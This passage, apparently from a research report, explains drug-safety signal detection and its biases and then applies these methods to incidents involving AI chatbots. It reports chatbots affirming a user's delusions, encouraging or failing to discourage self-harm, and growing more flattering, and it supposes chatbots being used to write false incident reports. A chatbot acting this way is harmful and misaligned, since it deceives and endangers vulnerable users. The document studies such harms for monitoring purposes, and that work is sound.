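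Masking had lowered the ratios about 5.5-fold by the study's estimate, so a drug that should have had a ratio of 5 would have looked slightly safer than average. Removing the dominant drugs multiplied the ratios of the remaining drugs by nearly the same factor, so it hardly changed their order. Masking therefore does more damage when analysts apply a fixed threshold than when they rank drugs by their ratios for the same event.

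The obvious remedy for masking is to remove the dominant products and repeat the calculation. *The Possible Role of Prescribing Medications, Including Central Nervous System Drugs* notes that the strongest masking comes from products for which the reaction is already known or heavily reported, so analysts have some idea where to start. This is harder to do for thousands of events, because someone must decide which products to remove for each one.

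Another remedy is stratification. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* used software to form the groups. The share of known reactions that the method flagged rose from 29.9% to 40.4%, but precision fell from 54.6% to 48.8%. With the grouping, the method flagged 1,307 more known reactions and 2,176 more pairs not known to be reactions. The test counts all 2,176 as errors, although any new harm the method flagged would be among them.

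Researchers disagree about how much masking matters. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But a new harm may well be one of those events. Severe masking can also affect events with many reports, as in the osteonecrosis study, which had about 24,000 cases.

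### Publicity

General publicity about a drug may barely change its ratios, but a news story about one harm increases reports of that harm much more than reports of others. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, 10 of which mention hair loss, and hair loss also makes up 1% of reports on other drugs, so the PRR is 1. If a television programme about the drug and hair loss prompts 30 more people to report it, the count becomes 40 out of 1,030 and the PRR rises to 3.9. Shrinkage would barely lower this PRR, because it mainly affects ratios based on far fewer than 40 reports.

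The programme may also make other drugs look safer, because the extra reports enter the comparison group for every other drug that might cause hair loss and raise its expected count. Something similar may have happened with tenofovir. If lawsuits prompted some of its osteonecrosis reports, those reports would have raised its ratio and lowered the osteonecrosis ratios of other drugs.

Analysts can repeat the calculation using only reports from before the publicity. If the ratio was already high, the publicity cannot have caused it. If the ratio rose only afterwards, the cause is less clear, because reports prompted by publicity are often true. Discarding the later reports removes the bias but may also remove the best cases.

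*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* includes media alerts among the biases that analysts try to reduce with subgroups, stratification or adjusted models. These statistical methods cannot show whether a particular person submitted a report because of a programme they had watched, so a reviewer still has to read the reports.

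### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication occurs when the illness that a drug treats causes the reported event. It produces some of the highest ratios in the literature. Doctors use the antifungal drug caspofungin against *Aspergillus* and other fungi. *Systematic analysis of echinocandin-associated adverse reactions using the FAERS database* found an ROR of 90 for caspofungin and *Aspergillus* infection, based on 66 reports. The ratio was 21 for septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection.

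The study accepted a signal only if four different statistics all exceeded their thresholds, and both of these pairs passed. Agreement among the four gives little protection here because they are all calculated from the same table of counts. The ratio for *Aspergillus* infection had a confidence interval of about 70 to 114, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio is high because people who take an antifungal drug tend to have fungal infections.

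*Real-world study of adverse events associated with ceftazidime/avibactam* found ratios of 5 for death and 19 for septic shock with an antibiotic combination used to treat serious infections. Patients sick enough to need it are much more likely to die than the average person in the database, whichever antibiotic they receive.

Reviewers can't dismiss these results outright, because an infection that continues during treatment may mean that the drug failed. Caspofungin had 548 reports of "drug ineffective". Reviewers can't use the two-by-two table to distinguish treatment failure from an infection mistakenly recorded as an event, but the narratives might help them do so.

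One remedy is to compare a drug only with others for the same type of illness. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tried this by calculating PRRs within therapeutic areas. If patients taking the comparison drugs also have fungal infections, those infections no longer stand out. But a smaller comparison group makes masking more likely. In the ADHD study, methylphenidate accounted for 51% of the reports in the comparison group. Using methylphenidate itself as the comparator amplified the signals for the other ADHD drugs 4.8-fold.

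Some researchers instead remove the illness's symptoms from the results. *Real-world assessment of sparsentan's drug safety framework* excluded event terms closely associated with the progression of the kidney disease that the drug treats. This reduces spurious signals, but if the drug made the disease worse in some patients, the analysis would probably miss it.

### Duplicates

Duplicate reports distort the results most when counts are low. If the expected count is 0.3 and one patient has the event, the raw observed-to-expected ratio is 3.3, but a single case doesn't meet the usual three-case minimum. If the hospital, the pharmacist and the manufacturer each report that same patient, and nobody links the reports, the count becomes three, the ratio becomes 10, and the drug-event pair passes several of the standard rules.

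*Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million raw records from the FDA and removed 3.4 million, or about 16%, as duplicates. The researchers did this mainly by keeping only the latest report under each case number, which removes the old copy when a company sends an update.

Disproportionality analysis counts a patient twice if they appear under two case numbers. Software can look for duplicates by comparing age, sex, dates, drugs and events, but many reports lack some of these details. Strict matching misses some duplicates, while loosening it can merge the reports of two similar patients. For a very rare harm, merging is the worse mistake because it can take the count below the minimum number of reports needed to flag a signal.

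Reviewers therefore check for duplicates again by hand. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* lists duplicates, publicity and underlying disease among the problems reviewers should look for when validating a signal. Checking by hand works for false alarms, since the reviewer will see the three suspiciously similar reports. But it can't recover a drug-event pair that never reached a reviewer because duplicates for another drug had raised the pair's expected count.

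### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions, from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug after a trial showed a raised risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) gives the heart attacks as an example of a harm that spontaneous reports detect poorly, because people have no particular reason to suspect a drug when someone has a heart attack. It also gives the example of lung infections in people who take proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

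Many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. If a 68-year-old smoker with high blood pressure had one while taking rofecoxib, the doctor could already explain it by age, smoking and blood pressure, and had little reason to suspect the drug. Unlike thalidomide's limb defects, a heart attack on rofecoxib looked like any other heart attack.

An individual doctor could have seen little of the harm from rofecoxib. In the trial that ended the drug's sale, patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 confirmed clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. At these rates, a doctor with 50 such patients on the drug would have seen about 0.75 events a year instead of 0.39, or one extra event roughly every three years.

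An invented example shows how uneven reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). A drug raises heart attacks among its 100,000 users from 800 a year to 1,600, but doctors blame age and smoking and report only one in 200, or eight cases. If the drug has 1,000 reports in total and heart attacks make up 1% of reports on other drugs, the PRR is 0.8. The drug also causes 10 cases of a rare skin reaction, and doctors report five of them because they know that drugs often cause it. If that reaction makes up 0.05% of reports on other drugs, its PRR is 10. The method flags the skin reaction but misses 800 extra heart attacks, and it would still miss them if more reports arrived in the same proportions.

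Researchers found the harm by counting all heart attacks, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug. In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks affected 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

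APPROVe, the trial behind the 2004 withdrawal, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the excess of heart attacks and strokes in the rofecoxib group could not be explained by a comparison drug protecting the heart. In 2005, FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues published a study of about 1.4 million people in a Californian health plan who had used painkillers of this type. Serious heart disease was about 1.6 times as likely among people taking rofecoxib as among those taking the related drug celecoxib.

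Common events therefore require a different source of data, and Arnaud points to health care databases that follow several million people. These can include a heart attack even if nobody suspects a drug caused it. They have their own biases, and they contain only events that bring people into contact with a doctor or hospital.

### Reporting ratios presented as risks

Anyone can download the FDA's reports and calculate thousands of ratios in an afternoon. Because the data are public and do not identify patients, researchers usually do not need patients' consent or approval from an ethics committee, according to the GLP-1 study. Readers can easily mistake the results for proof that a drug caused a harm, a measure of how often the harm occurs, or a ranking of drugs by safety.

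The sparsentan study wrongly describes a positive signal as one in which the "incidence rate" of an event exceeds its background frequency in the database. An incidence rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of people who took sparsentan, and the database does not contain that number.

Using disproportionality ratios to rank drugs by safety is a subtler misuse. Drug A may have a ratio of 6 for liver injury and drug B a ratio of 3 because A is newer, has had more publicity, is given to more patients with existing liver damage, or has fewer reports of other events. A reader who sees only the ratios may still conclude that B is safer and ask to switch.

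In 2024, specialists published READUS-PV, a reporting guideline for disproportionality studies. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on it through a survey and then a modified Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote over several rounds. The guideline is a checklist of 14 items for an article and four more for its abstract. The GLP-1 study came with a completed checklist and its analysis code.

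READUS-PV covers how to report an analysis and leaves the choice of method to other guidance. A paper could complete every item and still make a poor comparison, such as an antibiotic for dying patients against a hay fever tablet. The checklist should at least make such a comparison easier to notice, because the paper would report its comparison group. It may not reduce the number of weak papers, since the data are still free and journals still publish the results.

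### The defence of the method as triage

Supporters of disproportionality analysis accept most of these criticisms of the ratio as a measure of risk, but reply that regulators use it to decide which of millions of drug-event pairs a person should look at first. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls it a first-pass screening method, partly because fully investigating every statistical flag would take too many resources. On this view, a fair test of a flag is whether it prompts a useful investigation for an acceptable amount of work.

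Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the WHO programme's database, works this way. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes the three steps. Software first produces a list of drug-event pairs. Assessors then remove those that the product information already describes well, those with an obvious alternative explanation and those with too little information. Only the remaining pairs get a full review of the cases and the literature. An assessor would dismiss the pairing of caspofungin and *Aspergillus* infection in a few minutes at most.

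EMA's retrospective study is the best evidence for this defence. About seven evaluations for each important reaction caught early is a workload an agency can plan for. An agency with more staff can lower the threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* treats the choice of threshold as a balance between early detection, the number of signals and the resources available to review them.

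The triage argument is convincing for false alarms, including most of those caused by publicity, duplicates and confounding by indication, because a person can correct them later. It is much weaker for missed harms. The software at Uppsala selects which pairs the assessors see, so they may never see a masked reaction or a common event with a ratio of 0.8. EMA's study concluded that regulators should add statistical detection to their established methods. Statistical detection never flagged 109 important reactions in that study, which is a good reason to keep reading individual cases and running studies that do not depend on reports.

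## Running the same calculation on reports about AI systems

In principle, anyone with a collection of reports about AI could run a disproportionality analysis on it. Two December 2026 searches of computer-science preprints found no published example, but they did not cover medical journals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

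### What takes the place of the drug and the event

The "drug" could be a developer, a model, one version of a model, an app built on it or a whole type of system. The choice changes what the ratio means. If analysts compared all chatbots with all other AI systems, chatbots would have a high ratio for delusions and driverless cars would have a high ratio for collisions. Neither result would be much use, because the ratios would mainly reflect the different things these systems do.

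Defining the "event" requires a common list of harms. The AI Incident Database offers several, but none covers every incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Outside researchers have used a language model to sort the incidents into the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the researchers had not yet fully validated this tool.

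Even with a common list, there are too few incidents for this calculation. The database had 1,460 by mid-2026. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists OpenAI as the deployer in 3% of the incidents recorded at an earlier date. At that share, OpenAI would now have about 44 incidents, or fewer than two per subdomain if they were evenly spread, and the usual rules require at least three. Many incidents also have no identified "drug". Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, partly because people can see which platform carried a scam but not which tool produced it.

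The method would therefore need a much larger database of individual reports, like the ones regulators keep for drugs. The next two examples are invented and assume such a database with 10,000 reports about chatbots.

### A dominant chatbot hides a smaller one

In this example, chatbot A accounts for most of the reports.

| | Reports of delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 600 | 8,000 | 7.5% |
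| Chatbot B | 30 | 500 | 6.0% |
| All other chatbots | 15 | 1,500 | 1.0% |
| Total | 645 | 10,000 | 6.45% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for chatbot B depends on whether A is in the comparison group:

- With A included, the comparison group has 615 delusion reports out of 9,500, or 6.47%. B's PRR is 6.0/6.47 ≈ 0.93.
- Without A, the comparison group has 15 out of 1,500, or 1%. B's PRR is 6.0/1.0 = 6.0, with a chi-squared of about 43.

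Masking makes Chatbot B look slightly safer than average, even though it has six times the normal share of delusion reports. Chatbot A's PRR is 3.3, so reviewers would investigate A and might never look at B.

A market this lopsided is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT still had around 60% of web traffic to the main generative AI services by late 2025, even after losing share to competitors. Its share of press coverage could easily be higher.

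### A harm that every chatbot causes

Now suppose that delusions make up 5% of the reports on every chatbot. Chatbot A has 400 in 8,000, B has 25 in 500, and the others have 75 in 1,500. Every PRR is 1.0, even if all the chatbots are causing delusions.

Removing A does not change the ratios, because the remaining chatbots have the same 5% share. If a new feature doubled that share to 10% across the industry, the ratios would stay at 1.0. Collecting more reports would only narrow the confidence intervals around 1.0, making the falsely reassuring result look more precise.

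Drug databases are less vulnerable because they cover thousands of substances. If every drug in one class damages the liver, reports on the other classes still show how often liver damage normally appears. A database of chatbot reports allows comparison only with other chatbots, which are likely to share faults because their developers use similar training methods and copy each other's popular features, such as memory and a friendly manner.

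### Articles, cases and people

Collections built from news stories can contain many reports of the same event. A set of 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database came with 565 press reports, an average of about 7.5 per incident. An analyst who counted articles instead of incidents could meet the three-case minimum with a single crash.

The AI Incident Database merges articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor does this with software that compares only articles published within four days of each other, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

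A single entry can also represent thousands of people. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matches for 2025, which the software estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Sidhu and colleagues describe whether to count repeated failures of one model as one incident or many as an open problem. Until database editors decide, analysts cannot know what they are counting in the top left cell of the two-by-two table.

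### Versions that disappear before the reports arrive

A drug's composition usually stays the same for years, so reports on it accumulate. Suppose a fault raises a drug's reports of some event from the expected 0.1 a month to one a month. After 10 years, there are 120 reports instead of the expected 12.

If a chatbot has the same fault, but its developer replaces the model every two months and only one version is faulty, that version will get two reports on average, against an expected 0.2. If reports arrive independently, it has only a 32% chance of getting at least three reports.

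Combining the year's six versions doesn't solve the problem. The five good versions together add one report on average, which brings the total to three against 1.2 expected and lowers the ratio from 10 to 2.5. At these average counts, neither the faulty version alone nor the combined year would pass the usual threshold for the information component, the shrunk measure that the WHO programme uses.

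Real model versions can differ this much. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their estimates were about 60% until July 2025, 20% for the version that was the default in August and September, and 8% from October.

Late reports make it easy to blame the wrong version. The self-driving incidents reached the press an average of 170 days after they happened. If a family reported a July conversation in November, and the database stored only the date of the report, an analyst would attribute the harm to the November version, which gave bad answers at less than a seventh of the July version's rate. A report therefore needs the date of the conversation or a conversation number.

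### False reports and missing reporters

The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations without independently judging every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). This rule is sensible for collecting suspicions, but it leaves the ratios open to manipulation.

Suppose 5 of the 500 reports about a small chatbot describe delusions, the same 1% as for its competitors. A rival's supporters could use a chatbot to write 25 believable false reports of delusions in a few minutes. Submitting them would bring the count to 30 out of 525 and raise the PRR from 1 to 5.7.

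A developer could also lower its own ratio without any false reports. If chatbot B's developer added a prominent button for complaints about formatting, and this brought in 2,500 more reports, delusions would fall from 6% of B's reports to 1%. With chatbot A excluded, B's ratio would drop from 6.0 to 1.0, even though the same 30 people had reported delusions.

Nobody is in a position to report some other harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that is biased against certain postcodes. Even when people write freely about AI, they mostly describe what happened to them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and found that over 70% concerned harm to the writer. Concerns such as the concentration of power appeared too rarely to form their own category.

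### Trying the remedies on both examples

Analysts can change the comparison group in several ways. The next table applies four changes to the two invented examples, using three more invented assumptions:

- Half of chatbot B's 500 reports concern a new version, which accounts for 25 of B's 30 delusion reports.
- All of B's reports concern companionship, compared with 150 of the 1,500 reports on the smaller chatbots. Those 150 include nine of the smaller chatbots' 15 delusion reports.
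- Delusions make up 1% of reports on search engines and social media apps.

| Comparison group | PRR for B in the masking example | PRR for any chatbot in the class-wide example |
|---|---|---|
| All other chatbots | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| All other chatbots except A | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| The same chatbot's previous version | 5.0 | 1.0, if both versions cause the harm |
| Similar conversations on other chatbots except A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
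| Search engines and social media apps | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Removing the dominant product is easy and should be routine. Analysts can leave out each large chatbot in turn because there are so few, whereas doing the same for thousands of drugs would be far more work. Removing a product does shrink the comparison group, which makes the ratio less precise. With only 15 delusion reports left in that group, the 95% interval for B's ratio of 6.0 runs from about 3.3 to 11.

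Comparing versions of chatbot B leaves chatbot A out of the calculation. The comparison works best when every user moves to the new version on the same day. If users can choose, those who stay with an old model may be more attached to it, so any difference between the versions may come from differences between their users. News coverage can also change between versions.

Comparing similar conversations corrects for differences in what people use chatbots for, much as drug researchers compare medicines for the same illness. In this example, this correction removes B's signal, because delusions make up 6% of companionship reports on both B and the smaller chatbots. People already at risk of delusions may look for companionship from chatbots. Alternatively, long companionship conversations may cause delusions whichever chatbot people use, in which case the correction has hidden a harm that the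 whole class shares.

Only the outside comparison reveals the class-wide harm, but it requires a database that also collects reports on search engines and social media, preferably on the same form. Publicity can also distort it. A family that has read about delusions and chatbots may report a relative's breakdown after six weeks of talking to a chatbot, but not after six weeks on a conspiracy forum. That difference in reporting could produce a ratio of 5 even if the two were equally harmful.

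### Grouping conversations without a list of harms

Developers can also look for harms in their own conversation records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to search conversations with its model Claude for patterns nobody had specified in advance.

A language model first reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses these to group the answers. The model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. For research, the tool discards groups with too few users or conversations. Authorised safety staff can work without these minimums and trace a group back to individual accounts.

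In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's existing filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. These successes mostly concern people misusing Claude, so they are weaker evidence that Clio can find cases in which Claude harms its users.

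Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of its conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A safety team could use the finding to decide where to look for harm, although it does not show that anyone was harmed.

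The questions given to the model strongly affect the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. They should let it answer "nothing notable". Outside researchers struggle to catch such errors because they cannot read the conversations.

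Rare harms are harder to detect. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three cases, too few to form a group, even though a service with ten million conversations a day would have 100 cases daily. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies, after privacy testers linked one group to a particular open-source project. This will protect users better but make a new harm harder to see while it is still uncommon.

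The tool also analyses conversations one at a time, and Anthropic does not yet support studies that follow the same people over time. It could miss a delusion that develops over six weeks if each night's conversation looks like ordinary chat. It also does not show what happens after a conversation or on other companies' chatbots. But it can measure how common a pattern is among Claude conversations without using other chatbots as a baseline, so a harm that all chatbots share would not automatically cancel out.

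### Looking for changes around a release

Analysts can compare data from before and after a new model's release. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included a Claude release so that METR could compare use of Anthropic's coding tool before and after it. METR's early results suggest that newer models save people more time. A safety team could use the same design to check whether a particular type of distressing conversation became more common after a release.

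Rowe and colleagues found such changes from outside the companies. They used a language model to pick out posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026, then built a list of harms from those posts rather than starting with a predefined list. The model extracted short descriptions from each post, merged similar ones and organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

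One subcategory, grief over the loss of an AI companion, had no direct equivalent in the expert lists the researchers reviewed. It included about 8,500 posts, and in some of them users wrote about OpenAI's GPT-4o model as if someone had died. The number of posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o after a temporary return.

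A table of reports by product could easily have listed this harm under GPT-5, the product in use, even though users were upset about the replacement of GPT-4o itself. The nearest equivalent in drug safety is a reaction to stopping a medicine, which doctors can at least recognise as withdrawal.

Rowe and colleagues report that the effects of these changes were visible in the posts within days. The data support this, but the researchers identified the category after collecting all 18 months of posts, so they have not shown that an analyst in August 2025 would have recognised it that quickly. Keeping only the most common descriptions also favours harms that many people already discuss. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the filter had selected did not describe AI harms.

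A sudden change is also much easier to find than a slow one. If a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering with every update, no single release will stand out. If several companies release models in the same month as a major news story, analysts may not be able to tell which of these events caused a rise in complaints.

### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long worked with late and incomplete counts. In January 2026, Booth reported that Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, was adapting these agencies' methods to AI incidents, working with the AI Incident Database and a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance group. The team described the result in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

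The framework places each type of incident in one of six phases: no evidence that it has occurred, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm continues at a steady level. To choose a phase, analysts correct the counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of how much people use the technology, and adjust for media attention. They then use statistical software to find points where the pattern changed.

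Self-driving cars provide an unusually good test because California requires companies to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month from 2019 to early 2025, once from press incidents and once from the official collision reports. The two assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06, so the press data contained practically no information about the phase assigned from the official reports.

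Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. They read the press incidents and identified when Waymo and Cruise began to expand in California and when Cruise stopped. Some of these dates matched changes in the official record, but their paper also analyses the official data, so this was not a blind test. A fairer test would give the press reports to experts who had not seen the collision figures.

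For deepfakes, there is no official count to check against. The software found that risk moved to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. That result depends on how the team measured use, which was by counting the "stars" programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show interest among programmers more than use by fraudsters.

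The related framework by Mengesha and colleagues separates changes in the rate of harm from changes in use. They estimated that American users had about 4 million chatbot conversations relevant to self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with an undesirable response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate fell from 60% to about 33% while the total harm grew. To make these estimates, they applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps whose users and behaviour may be quite different. After allowing for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use was rising while the rate of harm fell.

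Unlike a reporting ratio, this calculation could reveal a harm common to all chatbots, because it uses conversations as the denominator. But an analyst has to name the harm before starting, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm. Disease surveillance has the same limitation when it counts cases of a known disease.

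## Checking whether the AI caused the harm and how often

Once a signal seems worth investigating, someone has to find out whether the product caused the harm and how many users it affects. Drug assessors first consider what else could explain each individual case. They then compare groups of people, because even a convincing case can't show how often the harm occurs.

### Scoring a single case

Under the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories.

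| Category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no illness or other drug explains the event, it fades after the drug stops, and it returns on restarting if anyone needed to test that |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the event fades after the drug stops |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
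| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data and expects to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns similar considerations into ten scored questions. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, gives the scoring rules. Totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means the drug is rated a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

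Dechallenge, or stopping the drug, adds one point if the patient improves, unless the improvement followed a nonspecific treatment or treatment of an underlying illness. Rechallenge, or restarting the drug, adds two points only if the event had cleared up and then unmistakably returned at a similar dose. Doctors rarely restart a drug on purpose after a serious reaction, so most rechallenge evidence comes from patients who restarted it for other reasons.

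*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, and over another sleepless night became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

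She was in hospital hours later. Doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic medication, and the delusions went away. After discharge she came off the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she had the delusions again.

The table scores her case twice, as a strict rater and a generous one might. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

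| Question | Yes | No | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow first use? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
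| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to similar products before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 2 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

The strict score is the better one. The stimulant, the antipsychotic and her sleep all changed along with her chatbot use, so neither her recovery nor her relapse shows the chatbot's separate effect. ChatGPT had also moved to GPT-5 by the time she relapsed, and she found it "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was coincidental. But after reading the logs from before her first admission, they concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusions form.

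Question 1 of the Naranjo scale adds a point if the reaction has been conclusively reported before, so the first case of an unforeseen harm can't earn that point. Raters also disagree when using the scale. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed in only 45% of cases.

### Language models as assessors

The FDA received more than two million drug reports in 2025, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can rate how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, gave 723 of the FDA's reports to GPT-5.2. It chose the same Naranjo category as human assessors for 45% of them. Adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, raised agreement to 72%. However, the researchers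 made this adjustment to match the human assessors' answers, which would not be available for a new report.

The disagreements show how little information the reports contain. The human assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing, but GPT-5.2 often gave the full two points by inferring that the timing was plausible. Questions 7, 8 and 9 scored zero in every case because none of the reports had the information on blood levels, dose changes or earlier reactions needed to answer them, and a better model could not supply facts that the reporter left out.

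*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among four model-based agents, one each to search the literature, check the drug label, look for objective evidence and reason about the case. A junior human assessor then turned their output into scores. The final categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs. Because a person did the scoring, this result doesn't show that the models could work alone.

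The system's rule that every psychiatric disorder is a subjective symptom would be a problem for chatbot cases, because subjective symptoms count against the point for objective evidence. But LiverTox's instructions would give Ms. A that point, because qualified staff observed her condition directly.

### RotaShield

UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that assessors typically need several cases to judge whether a drug caused a harm. They judge the cases together using the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, which include the strength of the association, its consistency across settings, its timing and its biological plausibility. Even a good series of cases doesn't show how often the harm occurs. Investigators need a denominator and a background rate to work that out.

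RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one section of bowel slides into the next and can block it. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, 12 in infants who fell ill within a week of a dose.

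Families had used about 1.5 million doses by then, and intussusception normally affected about 51 in 100,000 infants a year. The number of cases expected by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

1,500,000 × (1/52) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15.

The reports did not exceed the background rate, but they were still alarming. Doctors normally report only a small share of cases, and 12 reports against 15 expected cases would mean that they had reported most of the cases in the country. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use that month and started studies, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

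One of those studies compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The researchers found that the condition was about 22 times as likely 3 to 14 days after the first dose, and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The process from approval to withdrawal took under 14 months.

RotaShield was easy to investigate because the harm came within days and usually put the child in hospital, and because clinics had recorded the date of each dose. Few harms from chatbots are likely to have all three features.

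### Sentinel and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

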